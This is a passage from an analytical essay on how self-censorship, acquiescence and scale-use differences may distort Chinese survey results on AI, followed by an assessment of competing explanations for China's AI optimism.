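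| Online, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5 points |
| Online, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 14 points |
| Online, 2018 | Support for removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 23 points |
| Online, June 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 points |

The three results from 2018 come from the same survey of 1,602 people, which makes them the most useful for thinking about AI. The gap was small for local government and much larger for the presidential term limit, which China had abolished weeks before. People seem to conceal more when a subject is more dangerous to discuss.

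In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran four online list experiments and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents were the most likely to conceal their views. This matters for AI polls because online panels contain many young, wealthy people from cities.

However, researchers disagree about which groups conceal their views most. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, compared earlier studies and found contradictory results, especially for age. In their own data, the gap was similar in nearly every group except the poorest fifth.

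The table's figures on county officials come from Li and colleagues, who read some people a list of doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers and asked how many of these groups they trusted. Others heard the same list with county or district officials added. Even with 12,156 respondents, the estimate of 23.4% had a margin of error of 5 points.

The 37.8% comes from a different survey, in which people rated their trust from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues counted 6 and above as trust. With a cutoff of 7, the direct figure would have been lower and the gap smaller, so the 14-point gap can't be attributed to concealment alone.

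A list experiment can also suggest concealment where there is none. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, describes a check in which researchers in Russia put Fidel Castro on a list of world figures, assuming that Russians had no reason to lie about him. When asked directly, 60% said they supported him, but the list estimate was nine points lower. This may be because some people lose count or skim a longer list.

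If the Chinese experiments had the same fault, the two smallest gaps in the table could disappear, and a gap of 25 points would shrink to 16. Nobody knows whether the error was the same size in China, where the lists were different.

*When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) analysed three decades of list experiments and found that sensitivity bias was often below 10 points and sometimes negligible. Respondents overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points on average, one of the larger biases.

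### Studies that found little fear

Other methods have found less concealment. Huang, Intawan and Nicholson's *In Government We Trust* describes an experiment in which interviewers told randomly chosen respondents that the Communist Party was sponsoring the survey. If fear were inflating the answers, these respondents should have expressed more trust in the political system or refused to answer more often, but there was no significant increase in either.

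This is good evidence that mentioning the Party makes little difference, but weaker evidence that people answered honestly, since respondents who already assume officials can read their answers would be equally cautious in both groups.

In *Who is afraid of the Chinese state*, Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018) tested for fear of the state without asking political questions. They reminded some participants of the state and then had them evaluate television advertising. Feelings about one thing tend to affect judgements of the next, so people who feared the state should have rated the advertising worse. Instead, participants carried over positive feelings about the state to the advertising.

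Huang and colleagues gave participants a timed task in which they matched the word "government" with words for trust or distrust as fast as they could. A quicker match suggests a stronger association. The Chinese participants associated government with trust, regardless of how they had answered ordinary questions. The task leaves little time to invent an answer, though someone who has spent years being careful about politics might make the approved match by habit.

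These studies are compatible with the list experiments, because most people in China may well trust the central government while a sizeable minority say they do when they don't. Even where the table shows larger gaps, a majority usually still supports the national leadership.

### How far this applies to AI

No published list experiment appears to have tested questions about AI in China, so any correction has to be a guess. A large correction would be about 35 points, the biggest gap in the 2020 survey, which was on whether China's system of government was the best for the country. Subtracting 35 points from the 85% who told Ipsos in 2026 that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks leaves 50%, still above the American 38%. The same subtraction would eliminate China's lead in the KPMG study, where 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

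A correction that large is very unlikely. Calling a translation app unhelpful is far less risky than opposing the political system. Pollsters also seem to regard AI as a safer subject than politics. Edelman (2026) did not ask people in China whether recent events had lowered their trust in national leaders, or how well the government was bridging social divisions, but pollsters have asked Chinese respondents about job losses and existential threats from AI.

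Americans may also hide their real opinions. Huang and colleagues mention an old argument that people in democracies understate their trust in government to avoid seeming naive. Some Americans might play down their enthusiasm for AI for the same reason, which would make the real gap between the countries smaller.

On the other hand, AI is a state priority in China. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* describes the "AI Plus" initiative and a five-year plan to spread AI through many industries. Respondents may sense a correct answer even if nobody would punish them for a wrong one. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, raises the concern that some people treat surveys as tests, partly because schools examine students on Party ideology.

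The risk depends on the question:

| Subject of the question | Answer that probably sounds safest | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Own use of AI | None | Small |
| Benefits for society | AI does more good than harm | Somewhat too much optimism |
| Government regulation | In favour | Too much support |
| A pause in development | Against | Too little support |
| Cooperation with the United States | Unclear, as officials speak of both cooperation and rivalry | Could go either way |
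| Extinction or loss of control | Unclear, and shifting as officials discuss the danger more | Could go either way |

The question on regulation is the easiest to answer insincerely, because "Should the government regulate AI?" is partly a question about whether the government can be trusted with power. This is another reason to be cautious about the 85% to 91% support for regulation in the student survey and CLAI's 2023 poll.

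A small amount of concealment would affect the results on a pause most. Among the students in Beijing, 43.29% opposed a pause and 35.16% supported one. If about 4% of the students had privately supported a pause but said they opposed it, true support and opposition would have been equal. If 16% had done so, true support would have been 51% and opposition 27%, almost the same as Rethink Priorities found among American adults.

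Online list experiments have found gaps of 16 points, but those experiments were about the regime itself. Several prominent Chinese scientists had signed the open letter under their own names and kept their posts, so students had little reason to fear answering an anonymous question about the same idea. A gap of 4 points is plausible, but one of 16 seems far-fetched. The students' lead against a pause is therefore a doubtful measure of private opinion, but concealment probably doesn't fully explain their difference from Americans.

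People in China skip questions about their government unusually often. This may reflect caution, but Li and colleagues point out that it can also reflect a lack of knowledge, because people with less education skip such questions more. Lack of knowledge is the likelier reason that a fifth of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" about AI in the 2019 World Risk Poll, since few of them would have thought it risky to give an opinion on the subject.

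### Agreeing with everything, and reading scales differently

Some people agree with almost any statement out of politeness, haste or uncertainty, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, so acquiescence inflates its figures if it is more common in China than elsewhere.

The first Ipsos survey allows a partial check on whether Chinese respondents were simply agreeing with everything. In late 2021, 78% of them agreed with the statement about AI's benefits, but only 30% agreed that AI products made them nervous. Anyone who agreed with everything would be in both groups, so such people made up at most 30% of the sample. Subtracting them from the 78% leaves at least 48%, which is still more than the uncorrected 35% of Americans who agreed about the benefits.

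Other answers are also evidence that respondents were not agreeing automatically. Nearly two-thirds of the students in Beijing rejected the idea that AI could threaten the human race. In the small survey by Brauner and colleagues, which used a scale from −100% to 100%, Chinese respondents gave an average rating of 71.4% to AI raising living standards and −50.0% to criminals misusing AI, a wider spread than we would see if they approved of everything.

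Pollsters could directly measure how many people agree with whatever they read by reversing the statement for half the sample. If 85% of one half agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and 30% of the other half agree that it has more drawbacks than benefits, the two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people must be willing to agree with both statements.

Differences in how people use rating scales can also distort comparisons between countries. Edelman asks people to rate their trust in institutions from 1 to 9 and counts 6 or more as trust. If two people had the same mild confidence in business, but one in Chengdu marked 6 and one in Chicago marked 5, Edelman would count only the person in Chengdu as trusting. If a quarter of Americans marked 5 and all of them marked 6 instead, measured trust in the United States would rise by 25 percentage points.

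Psychologists have often found that East Asian respondents favour the middle of a scale while Americans use the ends more. That habit would make Chinese averages look more moderate, but its effect on a figure like Edelman's depends on how many answers fall near the cutoff. Differences in scale use could distort the size of the gap in trust, but they can't explain why people in China also report using AI more, since that is a question of fact.

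The 2018 list experiments and the Ipsos check both suggest that most of the optimism people express is sincere. It could still rest on little knowledge, or on something other than liking the technology.

### What the explanations rest on

Researchers and journalists usually give several reasons for Chinese optimism, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

| Explanation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
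| Visible everyday benefits | Polls on use and opinion |
| Trust that the state will step in | Polls on trust, and news reports of court cases |
| Decades of growth alongside new technology | Economic history and an essay, with indirect polling |
| National pride | An essay and official slogans, with indirect polling |
| Little public debate about extinction | An experiment on a different subject |
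| Adaptation learned in the layoffs of the 1990s | An essay that draws on history and anthropology |

None of these polls shows what causes optimism. They show only that optimism and a possible cause occur together in the same country, and China differs from the United States in many ways.

### Everyday benefits

Many people in China may be optimistic about AI because they already use it and it saves them time. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89% of online adults in China had used AI tools in the past year, nearly double the share in 2024. Of those users, 51% had used them both at work and privately.

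The timing doesn't fit well, though. While use nearly doubled, the share of Chinese respondents who told Ipsos that AI products excited them hardly changed. And most already saw more benefits than drawbacks before ChatGPT existed.

Experience with older kinds of AI might still explain the optimism. The people who told Ipsos in 2021 that AI products made their lives easier were presumably thinking of things like face recognition, navigation and smart speakers. But people who like AI are also more willing to try it, so optimism may be causing some of the use. Americans also use AI a good deal, yet only a third are excited by it.

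### Trust that the state will step in

People may worry less about a new technology if they expect the authorities to deal with its harms. In Edelman's survey of late 2025, trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations averaged 80% among Chinese respondents, compared with 47% in the United States. More direct evidence comes from the KPMG study, in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought current safeguards for AI were sufficient.

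Chinese courts have given workers some reason for this confidence. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) quotes a judge, Chen Shiyuan, who ruled that employers cannot shift the risks of "normal technological updates onto employees". She said companies should offer workers another post or training before ending their contracts. Courts in other large cities have made similar decisions.

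According to the headline, however, people remain anxious about their jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan describes surveys in which roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists ranked seven risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. The effect on jobs rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, and the participants advise the government and companies, so they don't represent the public. But they are likely to know how well the state can protect workers.

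South Korea doesn't fit this explanation well, because enthusiasm for AI is high there but trust in institutions is not. Ipsos found that 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI in 2026, not far below China's 83%. Yet Edelman puts average trust in South Korean institutions at 46%, slightly lower than in the United States. South Korea is also a democracy where people can criticise the government freely, which makes it harder to attribute high enthusiasm in the region to fear.

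Comparisons within a single country could also mislead. Li and colleagues found that people with health insurance or a pension said they trusted local officials more when pollsters asked directly, but this link disappeared in the list experiment. The apparent effect of welfare on trust may have arisen because people with these benefits exaggerated their trust more.

The same could happen with AI. If some respondents give approving answers whenever a question touches on official policy, a poll will show that people who trust the state also like AI, even if neither opinion influences the other.

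Evidence from other countries suggests that trust and similar values explain only part of the variation in views of AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used provisional World Values Survey data to sort 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven groups by their values, without using their opinions of AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups. That 13-point difference is far smaller than the 47-point difference between China and the United States in the 2026 Ipsos survey, though the questions were different.

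Trust, education, access to information and respect for experts also worked differently from country to country, so researchers would have to test the explanation with a survey in China.

### Decades of growth alongside new technology

Many Chinese adults have watched technology and living standards rise together. Qian points out that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025. Shoppers went straight from cash to paying by phone, many without ever having owned a bank card. Someone with these memories might reasonably expect the next invention to help as well. An American of the same age may associate recent technology with social media and closed factories.

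South Korea fits this explanation better than the one about trust, because it too grew rich within living memory. The KPMG finding that people in emerging economies are generally more positive about AI also fits this explanation better.

Confidence in China's future has weakened recently, however. Edelman found that 56% of Chinese respondents expected the next generation to be better off, down 13 points from a year earlier. But Ipsos found almost no change in enthusiasm for AI between spring 2025 and spring 2026. If people liked AI mainly because they expected life in general to keep improving, that enthusiasm would probably have fallen too.

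Defenders of the growth explanation could reply that optimism depends on past experience, which a bad year doesn't erase. South Korea supports this view, since only 23% of people there expect the next generation to be better off. A better test would compare regions within China. From 1991 to 2001, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold, while much of the industrial northeast collapsed. If growth explains the optimism, middle-aged people in the south should be clearly more hopeful about AI than their peers in the northeast. None of the published polls seems to report this comparison.

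### National pride

Chinese schools teach that the country suffered a century of humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution. Qian quotes a saying that Mao Zedong adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten", and argues that it still shapes how people think about technology. On this view, people support AI partly because they want China to be strong.

This would explain why people might approve of AI in general but dislike particular uses of it, such as face scanners in shops. It also fits the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences surveys. Between 2019 and 2023, respondents became less likely to rank China among the leaders in AI and less optimistic about the technology. But two surveys can't show that one change caused the other, and news about fraud at the time could also have made people less optimistic.

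Chinese respondents trust both domestic and foreign companies more than Americans do, which suggests that national pride is not the main factor. Edelman found that 90% of Chinese respondents trusted Chinese companies, while 60% of Americans trusted American ones. For foreign companies, the figures were 73% and 44%. The advantage of home companies was therefore almost the same in both countries, at 17 points in China and 16 in the United States.

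The question was about companies in general, so it doesn't rule out a special pride in AI. A pollster could test for that by asking half the sample about an AI model described as coming from a Chinese company, and the other half about the same model described as coming from an American one.

### Little public debate about extinction

Chinese experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but most of the Chinese public may have heard much less about this danger than Americans have, which could help explain the public's optimism. Nobody seems to have measured how often Chinese newspapers, television or social media discuss the subject, so it is uncertain even whether the public has heard less about it.

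The closest evidence concerns China's social credit system, a set of government schemes for rating and sanctioning people and companies. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Kostka, 2022) describes an experiment with 750 students in three regions. When researchers told students that the state could use the system for repression, support fell significantly. The students' earlier support was apparently sincere, but they had formed it without knowing an important fact.

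Opinions of AI might change just as easily. A pollster could test this by showing a random half of respondents the extinction warnings of Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists, then asking everyone about a pause. The effect might be modest. In YouGov's American experiment, mentioning the signatories' fears made little difference to support for a pause, although Americans had already heard a lot about the letter.

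A lack of debate might help explain why so few of the Beijing students were worried in 2024, but it can't account for the original gap between the two countries. China was already 43 points ahead of the United States in late 2021, when few Americans were discussing extinction from AI either.

Chinese people do discuss other dangers. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, cites search data as a sign of growing anxiety about AI. ChinaTalk's reporters, who also interviewed experts and ordinary people, argue that censorship alone doesn't explain why Chinese society has reacted to AI differently from America. The interviews can show what some people worry about, but not how many share those worries.

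### Qian and the "last bus"

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that much of the apparent enthusiasm for AI is a way of coping. In the late 1990s, the Chinese government let large parts of state industry shrink or fail, and more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the northeastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs.

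A job in a state enterprise usually came with housing, medical care, a pension and childcare, so these workers lost far more than their wages. The government set up re-employment centres and gave tax relief to firms that hired them, but the money was often too little or never arrived. Others were growing rich in the same years, and many people concluded that those left behind had not tried hard enough.

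According to Qian, people learned from this that nobody can stop a great economic change and that the only safe response is to join it early. Qian borrows the anthropologist Xiang Biao's idea of a "last bus", in which people rush to join every new trend because they fear no other will come. English was one such trend around 2000, and programming was another in the 2010s. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026, crowds queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, even though the government had warned that it was insecure.

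Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine and that the same person can feel both enthusiasm and fear, but objects that polls can't distinguish the two. Someone who thinks AI is useful and someone who thinks refusing it would ruin her career could both agree that its benefits exceed its drawbacks. Qian also notes that while 95% were willing to accept AI, 49% believed it would replace jobs.

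Some survey results fit this account. Most Chinese respondents told Ipsos in 2026 that they used AI tools without always trusting them. PBS also describes workers who are adapting to AI but fear that it will replace them.

The low level of nervousness is harder to reconcile with the idea that fear is driving the enthusiasm. If it were, Chinese respondents ought to be both excited and nervous, like many people in India and Thailand, but they are much calmer. Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, which partly addresses Qian's complaint about crude questions. Perhaps people are reluctant to admit nervousness, or they are anxious about falling behind but don't think of that as being nervous about AI products.

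Fear of falling behind also doesn't necessarily make people speak well of a technology. Many Americans use AI every week, some because their employers expect it, and still tell pollsters they don't like it. Qian offers the history of the layoffs as the reason Chinese workers under similar pressure would answer so differently. That history is well documented, but its influence on opinions of AI is conjecture.

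A survey could test the conjecture with a question that removes the competition: "Suppose that from tomorrow nobody in any country could use AI at work. Would you be mostly relieved or mostly disappointed?" An accountant who enjoys working with AI should be disappointed, because she would lose something she values. A colleague who learned to use it only because he feared for his job should be relieved, because he would lose the fear along with the tool. Both might have told Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

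Qian would be largely right if most of the people who see more benefits than drawbacks chose "relieved". If most of them chose "disappointed", their enthusiasm would be real in the ordinary sense. The question resembles one about a pause, so it would be wise to also put a version of it in a list experiment.

The pollster should also ask whether anyone in the respondent's family lost a state job in the 1990s. If Qian is right, people from such families would use AI about as much as others of the same age and education, but more of them would be relieved if it disappeared.
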